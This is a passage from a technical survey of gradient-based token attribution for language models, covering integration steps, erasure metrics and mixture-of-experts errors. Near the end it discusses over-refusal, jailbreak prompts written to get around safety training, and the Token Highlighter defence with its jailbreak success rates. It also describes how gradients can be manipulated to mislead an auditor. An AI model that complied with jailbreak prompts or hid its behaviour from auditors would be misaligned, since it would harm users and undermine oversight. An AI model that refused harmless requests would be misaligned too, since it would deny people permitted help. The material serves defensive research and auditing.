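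Low precision can distort the scores. Float16 can't represent numbers above 65,504, so a larger gradient overflows to infinity and makes the sum unusable. Bfloat16 covers a far wider range but keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, its values are 0.125 apart. If the logit rises from 20 to 21 between baseline and input, rounding alone can put the measured rise off by about a tenth, and extra steps won't correct that. Computing the final logits and summing the gradients in 32 bits avoids some of these errors.

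Fast attention kernels, such as FlashAttention, save memory by never storing the full table of attention weights. They support ordinary gradients, since developers use them for training. But users have to switch to a slower standard implementation when a method changes the backward pass through the attention weights, as AttnLRP does, or needs second derivatives, as HETA does.

Quantising a model's weights to 4 or 8 bits doesn't in principle prevent the software from computing gradients. The backward pass to the inputs only multiplies by the weights, and the software can expand them to 16 bits first, as the 70-billion-parameter run shows. But some fast routines for quantised models include no backward pass. Rounding the activations as well causes a bigger problem, because a rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its true gradient there is zero. In every case the scores describe the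 quantised model, which may behave differently from the original.

### How many steps are enough?

The usual way to check whether there are enough steps is to test completeness: the attributions should sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to bring the sum within 5% of that difference.

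Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, tested how the number of steps affects the error on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, with 100 texts from each of three datasets. For the larger BERT model on news articles, more than 60 of the 100 texts had an error within 5% at some step count up to 100, and 98 did at some count up to 1,000. But a few texts had errors above 700% even with 5,000 steps, and the error often rose again as the number of steps increased.

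They trace the problem to sharp spikes in the gradient. On many paths, the gradient is close to zero except in a narrow stretch, so the result depends on how many steps happen to land there. Suppose the output's rate of change along the path is 50 between $\alpha = 0.115$ and $\alpha = 0.135$ and zero elsewhere, so the correct total is 1.

| Steps | Points in the spike | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
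| 25 | 1 | 2 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 2 | 1.67 |

With 50 steps the total is exactly right by chance. A single total within 5% of the correct value is therefore weak evidence that the calculation has converged. In the texts that Makino and colleagues inspected, the errors were concentrated on a few features, so too few steps can make an irrelevant word look important.

One remedy is to keep doubling the number of steps for each text until the error settles. If the steps are equally spaced, this takes no more computation than the final run alone, because the points for 50 steps are also among the points for 100 and each doubling can reuse all the earlier gradients. A sensible rule is to stop when two successive totals are both within 5% of the difference in output between baseline and input, and the top words stay the same. The percentage is misleading when that difference is close to zero,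 because the error is divided by it. The absolute gap is then a better guide.

Large generative models seem to need more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine step counts between 100 and 1,500 on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the end-of-sequence token as the baseline. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the gap changed little beyond about 500 steps. The gap was more erratic for Qwen, and the researchers used 1,000 steps for that model. At 500 steps, integrated gradients require as much computation as occluding every token of a 1,000-token prompt, so they lose their main advantage over occlusion.

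Fewer steps may be enough if the user only wants to know which words matter most. Aghababaei and colleagues found that erasure results were almost identical from 50 steps upwards, although the completeness error kept falling until about 300. Similarly, Enguehard found that increasing the steps from 50 to 250 reduced this error from 0.304 to 0.055 but hardly changed comprehensiveness. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), which detects texts that an attacker has altered, used integrated gradients on RoBERTa to find the altered words. Its measure of how well the scores ranked those words stopped improving after 25 steps. The detector's overall F1 score rose from 0.803 with 10 steps to 0.839 with 100, while the time per text rose from 0.043 to 0.296 seconds.

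All three results come from classifiers of about BERT's size. Erasure tests tend to remove many words at once, so they can miss changes in the order of the top few. For a large generative model, 50 steps is a reasonable start for a ranking, but the user should compare the result with the ranking at 100 steps. Interpreto's default of 10 steps is too low to accept without that comparison. A claim about amounts, such as "this sentence accounts for 40% of the logit", also needs a small completeness error.

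### Errors that more steps can't remove

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each feed-forward block consists of many alternative blocks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and weights their outputs. The operation count then depends only on the parameters that each token uses, although memory has to hold all the model's parameters.

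Along the path from baseline to input, the router may switch a token from one expert to another. The output jumps at that point, and a jump has no gradient. Suppose the output equals $x$ below 0.5 and $x + 1$ at 0.5 and above. The output rises by 2 between 0 and 1, but the slope is 1 at every step, so integrated gradients total 1 however many steps the user takes.

Nguyen measured this effect on OLMoE-1B-7B with 60 questions. With the routing recomputed at every step, the median completeness error was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. Nguyen then reused the experts chosen for the real input along the whole path, letting only their weights vary. The median error fell to 37% at 50 steps and 17% at 200. Fixing the choice of experts lowered the error for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 of them at 200.

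This is strong evidence that switching experts causes much of the error, because nothing else changed between the two calculations. The same code was accurate to within 0.001% on a linear model, so a programming mistake is unlikely. Two other mixture-of-experts models, including Mixtral 8x7B, behaved similarly in smaller tests. But with the routing fixed, the baseline passes through experts that the router selected for the real text, so the scores explain a modified model that can't change its routing.

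The error can fall slowly without such switching. In Steerling-8B, the masked-diffusion model described earlier, the base version had an error of 26% at 128 steps and 18% at 256, and the instruction-tuned version still had an error of 13% at 2,048 steps.

When the completeness error is large, the scores can't be read as shares of the output, but their ranking may still be useful. On OLMoE, the error correlated only weakly with the results of two erasure tests (−0.26 and −0.22).

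### Cheaper approximations

The methods that use the least computation need only one backward pass. One of these is AttnLRP, a modified form of gradient×input. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses the same kind of method to study why language models fail on benchmarks. It also traces how relevance flows between hidden vectors in successive layers, which would normally take a separate backward pass for each vector. To save time, it batches many targets together and drops those with little relevance. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which scores a model's internal components, was faster than activation patching on all four models tested and used about as much memory.

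Faster attribution methods can give worse results. In Aghababaei and colleagues' tests, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP (which averages gradients at randomly chosen points) took about a tenth as long as integrated gradients but did worst in the erasure tests on all four text collections.

Another approach is to choose points on the path that reduce the error of the sum. Singhi and Swain (2024) do this in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* and report cutting computation by up to a factor of four. Users can also take more steps only where the calculation needs them. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a language model's uncertainty, compares a prompt with 128 reference texts. It used 512 steps each for 123 of them and 2,048 each for the other five, which is 28% of the steps needed to use 2,048 for every reference. That figure excludes trial runs and checks.

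Pramanik and colleagues sped up HETA, their second-order method, by splitting long texts into overlapping windows. On inputs of 2,048 tokens, this cut the time for 1,000 examples from 1,230 to 690 seconds and lowered an erasure score from 0.58 to 0.54. Simplifying the curvature calculation as well reduced the time to 580 seconds. These times look too short for a large model. HETA masks each token in turn, so each example needs 2,048 forward passes, which would take about eight minutes on a 6-billion-parameter model such as GPT-J at the speed assumed above. The reported time without windows is 1.2 seconds per example, so it must come from a much smaller model or leave out most of the masking.

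Occlusion has shortcuts of its own. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists three from earlier work and studies how few runs are enough to estimate the effect of every single deletion, assuming that the model responds stably:

- **Caching:** in an autoregressive model, masking a token leaves everything before it unchanged, so the software can reuse the stored results for those positions. In the example with 1,000 prompt tokens, this saves about 40% of the work.
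- **A proxy model:** a smaller model estimates the effects, which works only if it relies on the same parts of the text as the large one.
- **Hierarchical deletion:** the user removes whole sentences first and then tests single tokens only in the sentences that mattered. If the prompt has 40 sentences of 25 tokens, testing every sentence and then every token in the top three takes 115 runs instead of 1,000. That is close to the cost of integrated gradients with 50 steps, and every score is the measured effect of an actual edit. Like any occlusion of one part at a time, it can miss two sentences that state the same fact.

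## Do gradient token scores pass erasure tests?

The erasure tests described so far mostly used classifiers of about BERT's size. On large language models, gradient scores usually do better than random rankings but sometimes do no better, and how the methods rank against each other changes from test to test.

### Four measures on one sentence

Suppose a classifier reads "The acting was truly superb", and an attribution method ranks "superb" first, "truly" second and "acting" third.

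| Text that the classifier receives | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0.90 |
| "superb" erased | 0.60 |
| "superb" and "truly" erased | 0.50 |
| "superb", "truly" and "acting" erased | 0.45 |
| Only "superb" kept | 0.80 |

The top 20% of this sentence is one word, which gives the following results:

- **Comprehensiveness** is the drop after erasing the top words: $0.90 - 0.60 = 0.30$. Higher is better.
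- **Sufficiency** is the drop when only the top words remain: $0.90 - 0.80 = 0.10$. Lower is better.
- **Log-odds** is the change in the log probability after erasing the top words: $\ln 0.60 - \ln 0.90 = -0.41$. More negative is better. The name is misleading, because the change in the actual log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, would be −1.79.
- **The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC)** summarises the drops at several erasure levels. Averaging the three levels in the table gives $(0.30 + 0.40 + 0.45)/3 = 0.38$. Higher is better.

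If another method ranked "acting" first, and erasing that word alone lowered the probability to 0.85, that method's comprehensiveness would be only 0.05. All four measures use the scores only to rank the tokens, so they can't show whether a score of 0.6 means twice as much as 0.3. Papers differ in the levels they use, how they erase tokens and whether they measure probabilities or logarithms, so values from different papers are rarely comparable.

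### Erasing with zeros or with padding

The earlier benchmark by Liu and colleagues used AOPC, and integrated gradients clearly beat gradient×input in only one of its twelve settings. The table shows that setting (translation with Gemma 3 4B) and two others. The values come from log probabilities, so more negative is better. Each cell gives two results, the first with erased tokens replaced by zero vectors and the second with them replaced by padding.

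| | Llama 3.2 3B, stories | Gemma 3 1B, translation | Gemma 3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.23 → −0.34 | −0.41 → −0.85 | −0.18 → −0.14 |
| Gradient length | −1.16 → −1.35 | −1.30 → −1.03 | −1.06 → −0.42 |
| Gradient×input | −1.12 → −1.32 | −1.36 → −1.03 | −1.17 → −0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.69 → −0.77 | −0.87 → −1.02 | −1.34 → −0.42 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.17 → −1.35 | −1.29 → −1.04 | −0.99 → −0.48 |
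| Fisher Scope | −1.17 → −1.37 | −1.39 → −1.03 | −1.20 → −0.46 |

When zero vectors replace the erased tokens, integrated gradients on Gemma 3 4B beat Fisher Scope, the best of the new methods, by an average of 0.145 over 1,000 passages (95% confidence interval 0.112 to 0.178). With padding instead, they lose this advantage. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma's mixture of local and global attention might explain the exception, but the architecture was the same in both tests, so the choice of eraser evidently matters more here. Their integrated gradients start from a zero baseline, which matches the zero eraser, although the same match did not help on Llama.

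In the Gemma 3 1B column, a random order with padding already scores −0.85, and every method scores between −1.02 and −1.04. Most of the damage comes from erasing tokens, regardless of which ones, so the test barely distinguishes the methods.

Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope did well on a test that measures the target word's probability, even though neither uses the target word. In ten of the twelve settings with zero vectors, one of them significantly beat both gradient×input and integrated gradients. Liu and colleagues conclude that likely predictions depend on the same tokens that move the whole distribution. Alternatively, erasing a token may disrupt the model in general, which would favour scores that measure general disruption. Some margins were small, such as 0.029 for translation with Llama 3.2 3B.

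### A different order on Llama 3.1 8B

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* found that integrated gradients did much better than gradient×input. The paper's own method, which can score internal components as well as input tokens, sends the target token's row of $W$ backwards through the network with most of the activations frozen, much as AttnLRP does. The tests measured the probability of the correct next token when the top-scoring tokens were replaced by zeros (disruption) and when all the other tokens were (recovery). Each probability was plotted against the number of top-scoring tokens, and the area under the curve was computed. The table shows the recovery area minus the disruption area on Llama 3.1 8B, where higher is better.

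| | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient×input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention weights, averaged | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Gradient×input did no better than a random order on factual statements and barely better on film reviews. On all three datasets, integrated gradients did better than gradient×input but worse than averaged attention weights, which take only a forward pass.

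Two differences in design could explain why these results contradict those of Liu and colleagues. The first is which tokens the test may erase. Liu and colleagues could erase any token in the prompt, including the words just before the predicted one, and erasing those may damage a prediction regardless of their meaning. To avoid this, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* erased tokens only inside the passage or review when it tested passages and reviews. If the plain gradient favours words near the predicted one, this difference would explain why it did so well in one study and so badly in the other. It doesn't explain the results on factual statements, where any ordinary token could be erased.

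The other difference is probably the reduction. Liu and colleagues took an L2 norm for gradient×input, whereas a signed sum suffers from the cancellation that normalisation layers cause. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* also measured the gap between each method's total and the target logit. For gradient×input, the gap was 1.01 times the logit, as expected if the signed scores summed to almost zero.

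### Soft metrics

Ordinary erasure tests ignore the sizes of the scores. Soft metrics use them. They rescale each token's score $s_i$ to lie between 0 and 1, then keep the token with probability $s_i$ and otherwise set its embedding to zero. A token with a score of 0.9 survives in nine out of ten samples. Soft sufficiency (Soft-NS) and soft comprehensiveness (Soft-NC) are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

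Each $H$ is a Hellinger distance, which measures how far the next-token distribution has moved from the original, from 0 to 1. $H_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero. $H_{\text{keep}}$ is the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to be kept, and $H_{\text{remove}}$ is the distance when they tend to be removed.

Huang and Chan noticed that these metrics reward methods with higher average scores. Suppose method A gives four words scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and method B gives them 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04. Both rank the words the same way, but A's samples keep 1.6 words on average and B's keep 0.88, so A tends to get the better soft sufficiency score.

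The effect was large on full-length film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient×input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

Random scores beat every established method in the table. Only Grad-ELLM did better. It is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, and it also kept many words. A study using the uncorrected metric could therefore recommend a method simply because it assigned high scores.

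Their correction, π-Soft, raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average becomes a fixed value $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

In the example, $\alpha = 2$ turns A's scores into B's, so the two methods become identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve. They use three classification datasets and two writing datasets. The table gives averages, and higher values are better in every column.

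| | Sufficiency, 7–8B models | Sufficiency, Llama 3.1 70B | Comprehensiveness, 7–8B models | Comprehensiveness, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.427 and 0.365 | 0.510 | 0.779 and 0.499 | 0.377 |
| Gradient×input | 0.504 and 0.467 | 0.595 | 0.878 and 0.493 | 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 and 0.458 | 0.601 | 0.864 and 0.499 | 0.366 |
| Attention weights | 0.493 and 0.461 | 0.619 | 0.768 and 0.507 | 0.416 |

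Both gradient methods clearly beat random scores on sufficiency for all three models, but they beat them on comprehensiveness for only one. More than half of gradient×input's comprehensiveness lead for that model comes from one dataset of yes/no questions. The values on that dataset exceed 2 because erasing some of the words changed the output more than setting everything to zero did.

Huang and Chan also point out that most methods beat random scores only when the samples keep more than half of the text. They can't tell whether this is because the model needs that much context to do the task or because the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

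Ordinary deletion tests on the same classification tasks gave similarly mixed results. Huang and Chan erased 5% of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the model changed its answer. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, deleting words in integrated-gradient order scored 0.169, slightly worse than the 0.177 for a random order. In the reverse test, which starts with no words and restores the highest-scored ones first, integrated gradients did much better than random, scoring 0.128 against 0.172, where lower is better. They used only 16 integration steps, so numerical error may have weakened the scores.

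### Erased text is unlike the training data

The main objection to all these tests is that erased text is out of distribution. When a zero vector replaces "superb" and the probability of "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the test can't separate the effect of losing a piece of evidence from the effect of an input unlike anything the model saw in training.

There is direct evidence that ordinary classifiers handle missing words badly. In the 2024 study of masked fine-tuning described earlier, Madsen and colleagues gave normally fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers texts in which every token was masked. The classifiers did worse than they would have by always predicting the most common label.

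Random erasure also produces strange text, so comparing a method with it corrects for only the average damage this causes. Some tokens may be especially disruptive to lose, such as the first token in a prompt, which often acts as an attention sink. A method that ranks such tokens highly would do well even if they carried no evidence for the answer.

Soft metrics are meant to reduce the problem by avoiding a hard cut-off between kept and erased tokens. In the version Huang and Chan describe, however, each sample randomly keeps an embedding or sets it to zero. The model therefore still receives text with missing tokens, which Huang and Chan acknowledge may differ from natural text.

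### Retraining after erasure

One response is to retrain the model on erased text so that it learns to handle the gaps. If accuracy still falls more than it does with random erasure, the erased tokens must have carried information that the rest of the text could not replace.

Retraining can make a correct score look wrong when a text repeats itself. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a classifier might rely on "great" alone. Once a mask token hides "great", the retrained classifier can learn to use "liked" instead, so its accuracy stays high even though the original score for "great" was right. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) therefore mask the top 10% of tokens, retrain the model, score the remaining tokens with the new model, and repeat. On an artificial problem with four interchangeable features, this procedure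 removed the informative features first, while retraining without new scores did not.

Their summary measure is the area between the accuracy curve for random masking and the curve for the method. It is a percentage of the area for an ideal method that brings accuracy down to its lowest level at once. Zero means no better than random. These are the results for RoBERTa:

| | Plain gradient, L2 norm | Gradient×input | Integrated gradients |
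|---|---|---|---|
| Medical notes, anaemia | **18.2** | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Medical notes, diabetes | **57.9** | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| Film reviews | 25.4 | 16.9 | **35.1** |
| Film-review sentences | 26.1 | 18.6 | **32.9** |
| Sentence pairs | 50.7 | 41.0 | **56.7** |
| Artificial stories, one supporting fact | **64.2** | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| Artificial stories, two supporting facts | **57.8** | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| Artificial stories, three supporting facts | **34.0** | 22.4 | −27.9 |

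The plain gradient did best on five datasets and integrated gradients on three, even though the plain gradient takes about a fiftieth of the computation. Gradient×input never did best. On the hardest stories, integrated gradients did worse than random. The results also depended on the network. On sentence pairs, integrated gradients scored 56.7 for RoBERTa and −13.9 for an LSTM. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no method can be recommended in general and that users need to test methods on their own model and task.

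Retraining can also make a good method look bad. The scores may lead the test to mask "bad" in negative reviews, where it supports the label, but leave it in positive ones. The retrained model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review, so accuracy may rise after erasure. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can only lower a method's result, so a good result is still evidence for the method.

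A more basic limit is that the test measures whether the chosen tokens carry information that a newly trained model of the same kind can't recover, not how the original model responds to erased text. Someone auditing a deployed model needs to know about that model, and retraining a large one ten times would be impractical anyway.

### Training the model to accept missing words

The alternative is to prepare the model for erasure once, before explaining its predictions. Masked fine-tuning does this by masking tokens in only half of each training batch. Across 16 datasets, this did not reduce accuracy on complete texts. Madsen and colleagues then used a statistical test to compare the model's internal vectors on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. The test flagged few masked texts as out of distribution, apart from some cases in which every token was masked.

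On film-review sentences, occlusion scored 51.6 on the unnormalised area measure, compared with 31.8 for signed integrated gradients and 12.2 for the plain gradient's L2 norm. A search for the most damaging masking order scored 56.4. On the artificial stories with two supporting facts, signed integrated gradients and occlusion scored about the same (40.3 and 40.2). Occlusion has an advantage because the test also masks tokens, but that is a good reason to use it if the goal is to know the effect of masking.

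The change of test also changed how the gradient methods compared. On those stories, the plain gradient had been ahead of unsigned integrated gradients under retraining, 57.8 to 42.0. With masked fine-tuning, the two were nearly equal, at 96.3 and 98.3. The comparison is loose because the two tests examine differently trained models, but at least part of integrated gradients' earlier deficit may have come from retraining rather than from its scores.

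In their 2021 paper *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal trained classifiers on texts with missing tokens. They removed a fixed number of tokens, and masked fine-tuning later extended this to any number. They also compared attribution methods with random search, which tries random sets of tokens and keeps the one that does best on the erasure test. Across six text-classification datasets, only their own local search consistently beat random search; gradient methods did not. If the goal is a small set of tokens that does well on an erasure test, searching for it directly is more reliable than ranking tokens by their gradients.

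### Replacing a word with other words

A third reply avoids gaps altogether. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a prompt token by comparing the response's probability given the whole prompt with its average probability over everything that could have stood in the token's place:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{v} P(r \mid p_{i \to v})\; P(v \mid \text{rest of the prompt})}$$

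Here $r$ is the response, $p$ is the prompt, and $p_{i \to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ at position $i$. The second factor gives more weight to replacements that fit the surrounding text. An autoregressive model predicts each token only from the text before it, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to also account for the text after position $i$.

Suppose the last word of the example sentence could be "superb", "good" or "bad", with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and that the response "positive" has probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.10 with those words. The weighted average is 0.635, so "superb" scores $\log(0.90/0.635) = 0.35$.

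The model reads only sequences of real tokens, and the unlikely ones have little weight, which answers most of the objection. The exact sum takes a lot of computation because it needs one run for every token in the vocabulary at each position. The score also means something different from an erasure score. If the context makes a positive word almost certain, "superb" gets a score near zero, even if the model relied on it completely. An erasure test could use the same average in place of a mask token, which would show how much of a method's result depends on gaps in the text.

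### When completeness and erasure disagree

Erasure tests use the order of the token scores, while completeness only requires the scores to sum to the change in the model's output. Multiplying every score by ten therefore breaks completeness without changing the erasure result. Assigning the whole change to the first token satisfies completeness without showing which tokens affected the output.

The two checks gave different results on OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model on which integrated gradients had large completeness errors. Nguyen erased or restored up to 12 tokens in order of their scores and compared the result with five random orders. The scores did better than random for 91% of the predicted tokens when erasing and for 78% when restoring, so rejecting them for their completeness errors would have discarded useful rankings. However, beating random is a weak test, and these percentages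 don't show how close the rankings came to the best possible order.

An erasure test is therefore more relevant than completeness to a claim about which tokens matter most, provided the test follows the same Attribution Contract as the scores.

### Gradients can be manipulated

A developer can change a model's gradients while barely changing its predictions. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues showed this in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020). They merged a normal model with a second network trained to have large gradients on chosen tokens and almost no effect on the output. The merged model's predictions stayed nearly the same, but gradient methods gave high scores to irrelevant tokens such as "the" and "of". The attack worked for text classification, for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and for question answering.

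A small example shows how this is possible. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if a word is present and 0 if the baseline replaces it. The honest model is $F = x_1$, which relies only on the first word. Now add a term:

$$\tilde F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - 3x_1x_2(x_1 - x_2)$$

The added term is zero whenever either word is missing, and also when both are present. The two models therefore give the same output for all four possible texts, but their attributions differ:

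| | Output change when word 1 is erased | Output change when word 2 is erased | Gradient×input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | −1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Altered model | −1 | 0 | (−2, 3) | (0, 1) |

Integrated gradients now assign the full score to the word that the model ignores. They are still complete, since the scores add up to 1 for both models. The altered model differs from the original only at blended inputs, which affect the gradients but are never produced by text.

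An erasure test detects this manipulation because it runs the model on actual texts, which shows that the second word has no effect. An auditor who receives a model from someone with a reason to hide its behaviour should therefore not rely on gradients alone. Because the attack is deliberate, it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such misleading gradients, but it does show that correct predictions are no evidence that the gradients are informative.

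### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit. It applies under three conditions:

1. The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear means that if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.
2. The model could be any member of a rich family of functions, as neural networks are.
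3. The user wants to infer from the scores how the output would respond to changes in a feature near its actual value.

Under these conditions, a rule that reads the answer off the scores can do no better than random guessing in the worst case. The reason is that many models share the same scores but respond differently. Take a single input with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, and compare

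$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 4x - 3x^2$$

Both functions rise from 0 to 1, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1 for both. But raising the input to 1.1 increases $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $g$ to 0.77. A user who sees only the score can't know which will happen. Bilodeau and colleagues connect this problem to practical tasks, such as finding features that a model uses but shouldn't, or telling someone what to change to get a different decision.

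The theorem does not rule out several uses of attribution. Complete scores still, by definition, divide up the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. If the model is known to be simple, such as a linear one, the scores determine how it responds. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, because it is not a complete method. The gradient correctly describes the effect of small enough changes to an embedding.

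The result also concerns the worst case over arbitrary functions, so a method with no guarantee may still do well on a trained network. The planted-shortcut experiments and the better erasure results above are evidence of this for particular models. The theorem shows that satisfying the axioms doesn't guarantee that integrated gradients are informative about such changes.

Nguyen notes that integrated gradients on OLMoE fall outside the theorem, because switching between experts breaks completeness. This doesn't make them more trustworthy, since a method outside the theorem has no guarantee of success either. If a user can state the question exactly, such as whether the model would still refuse a request without a certain sentence, Bilodeau and colleagues advise running the model repeatedly on changed inputs and measuring the answer.

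## What can token scores show about refusals and jailbreak prompts?

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but a trained model may also refuse a harmless question such as "How do I kill a Python process?" (over-refusal). Or it may carry out a dangerous request contained in a jailbreak prompt, a text written to get around the training. In either case, a developer may want to know which words in the prompt caused the response. This is easier to check than most attributions, because the developer can change a word and see whether the model refuses.

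### Turning a refusal into one number

Gradient attribution explains a single number, but a model can word a refusal in many ways. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) recognises refusals by matching answers against nearly 40 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "I must respectfully point out". Some of these, such as "I do not" and "It is not", also open ordinary answers.

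The simplest target is the first token of the refusal, which suits a model that nearly always refuses in the same words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that when Qwen3-1.7B declines to answer, it almost always begins "As of my knowledge cutoff". An internal refusal signal in that model pointed most strongly to spellings of "as". The paper calls the opening "a propensity, not a guarantee", so it also uses a judge to grade the answers. In other models the first token is often "I", which could begin either "I can't" or "I can help".

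A fixed phrase is a less ambiguous target, but the model may rarely write it. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used the log-probability of "I can't" to study refusals in Llama 3.2 3B. They predicted this number from the model's internal features and looked for the cut-off that best separated refused prompts from answered ones. The cut-offs lay between −25.7 and −28.2, which correspond to probabilities below one in a hundred billion. They note that the log-probability is low even for prompts that the model refuses. Attribution scores for such a phrase explain changes in the probability of words that the model would almost never write. The user should check that the phrase is likely on the refused prompt before computing scores. A tiny probability can also mean that the prompt ends before the point where the chat template begins the answer.

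Even a likely phrase can mislead, because a word in the prompt may change how the model refuses without changing whether it refuses. Suppose a model responds to three versions of a prompt with these probabilities:

| Prompt | "I'm sorry" | "I can't" | An answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please tell me how to kill a Python process" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Without "Please" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With "stop" instead of "kill" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

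Scoring each word by the drop in the target gives:

| Target | "Please" | "kill" |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "I'm sorry" | **1.10** | 0.69 |
| Log-probability of either refusal | 0 | **0.69** |
| Log-probability of either refusal minus log-probability of an answer | 0 | **1.79** |

With "I'm sorry" as the target, "Please" looks like the main cause of the refusal, although removing it leaves the total probability of refusing at 0.8. A better target adds up the probabilities of many openings before taking the logarithm:

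$$F(x) = \log\sum_{r\in R} p(r\mid x) - \log\sum_{c\in C} p(c\mid x)$$

Here $R$ is a list of openings for refusals and $C$ is a list of openings for helpful answers. No opening should be the beginning of another on the same list, or the sum will count some answers twice. The user has to run the model on every opening, but these runs fit in one batch and the result is still a single number.

This target still ignores everything after the opening, and some answers refuse at first and then help. When Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) graded answers by hand for *Beyond Over-Refusal*, they needed a "partial refusal" category that included such answers.

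Another option is to attribute an internal signal, which doesn't depend on how the model words its refusal. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) appended 24 harm-related words to 96 prompts, and did the same with 24 neutral words of matching length. They read the model's internal vector just before the answer begins and averaged the difference that the harm-related words made. A prompt's position along this average direction gives a single number. In eight models, inserting a word changed both this number and the refusal rate, and the two changes had a rank correlation between 0.32 and 0.77. They edited prompts and did not compute gradients, but the same number could serve as a gradient target. In the models with the lowest correlations, the token scores would explain something only loosely related to refusing.

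### Token Highlighter

*Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) uses gradient scores to defend against jailbreak prompts. It takes the gradient of the log-probability that the model begins with a fixed affirmation, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this," and scores each prompt token by the length of its gradient. Before the model writes its answer, the defence shrinks the embeddings of the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens to 30% of their length in Vicuna 7B and 50% in Llama 2 7B. The defence takes one extra forward and backward pass.

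The test used 100 harmful requests in six kinds of jailbreak prompt. A separate safety model judged whether each answer was unsafe. On ordinary requests, Hu and colleagues also measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers over an older OpenAI model's answers. As a control, they shrank randomly chosen tokens.

| | Vicuna, jailbreaks that succeed | Vicuna, answers preferred | Llama 2, jailbreaks that succeed | Llama 2, answers preferred |
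|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.730 | 0.772 | 0.115 | 0.763 |
| Random tokens shrunk | 0.550 | 0.743 | 0.030 | 0.775 |
| High-scoring tokens shrunk | 0.142 | 0.698 | 0.018 | 0.747 |

The Vicuna result is good evidence that the scores identify tokens that matter for compliance. Shrinking high-scoring tokens worked better than shrinking random ones on all six kinds of prompt, with differences of 0.17 to 0.71. Some of the effect may come from general damage to the answers, since a garbled answer counts as safe and the quality of ordinary answers also fell. But quality fell much less than the number of successful jailbreaks. The Llama 2 result is weak evidence either way, because the rates of 0.018 and 0.030 are only 11 and 18 successes out of 600.

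The result also depends heavily on how far the embeddings shrink. On Vicuna, the jailbreak success rate was 0.142 when embeddings kept 30% of their length, 0.463 at 40% and 0.597 at 50%. Normalisation may be part of the reason, since it largely undoes moderate shrinking before the first attention layer.

Hu and colleagues tried three wordings of the affirmation, and the success rate on Vicuna stayed between 0.142 and 0.145, so the defence is not sensitive to the exact phrase. The three targets may still give different token rankings, because different selections of a quarter of the tokens could work equally well.

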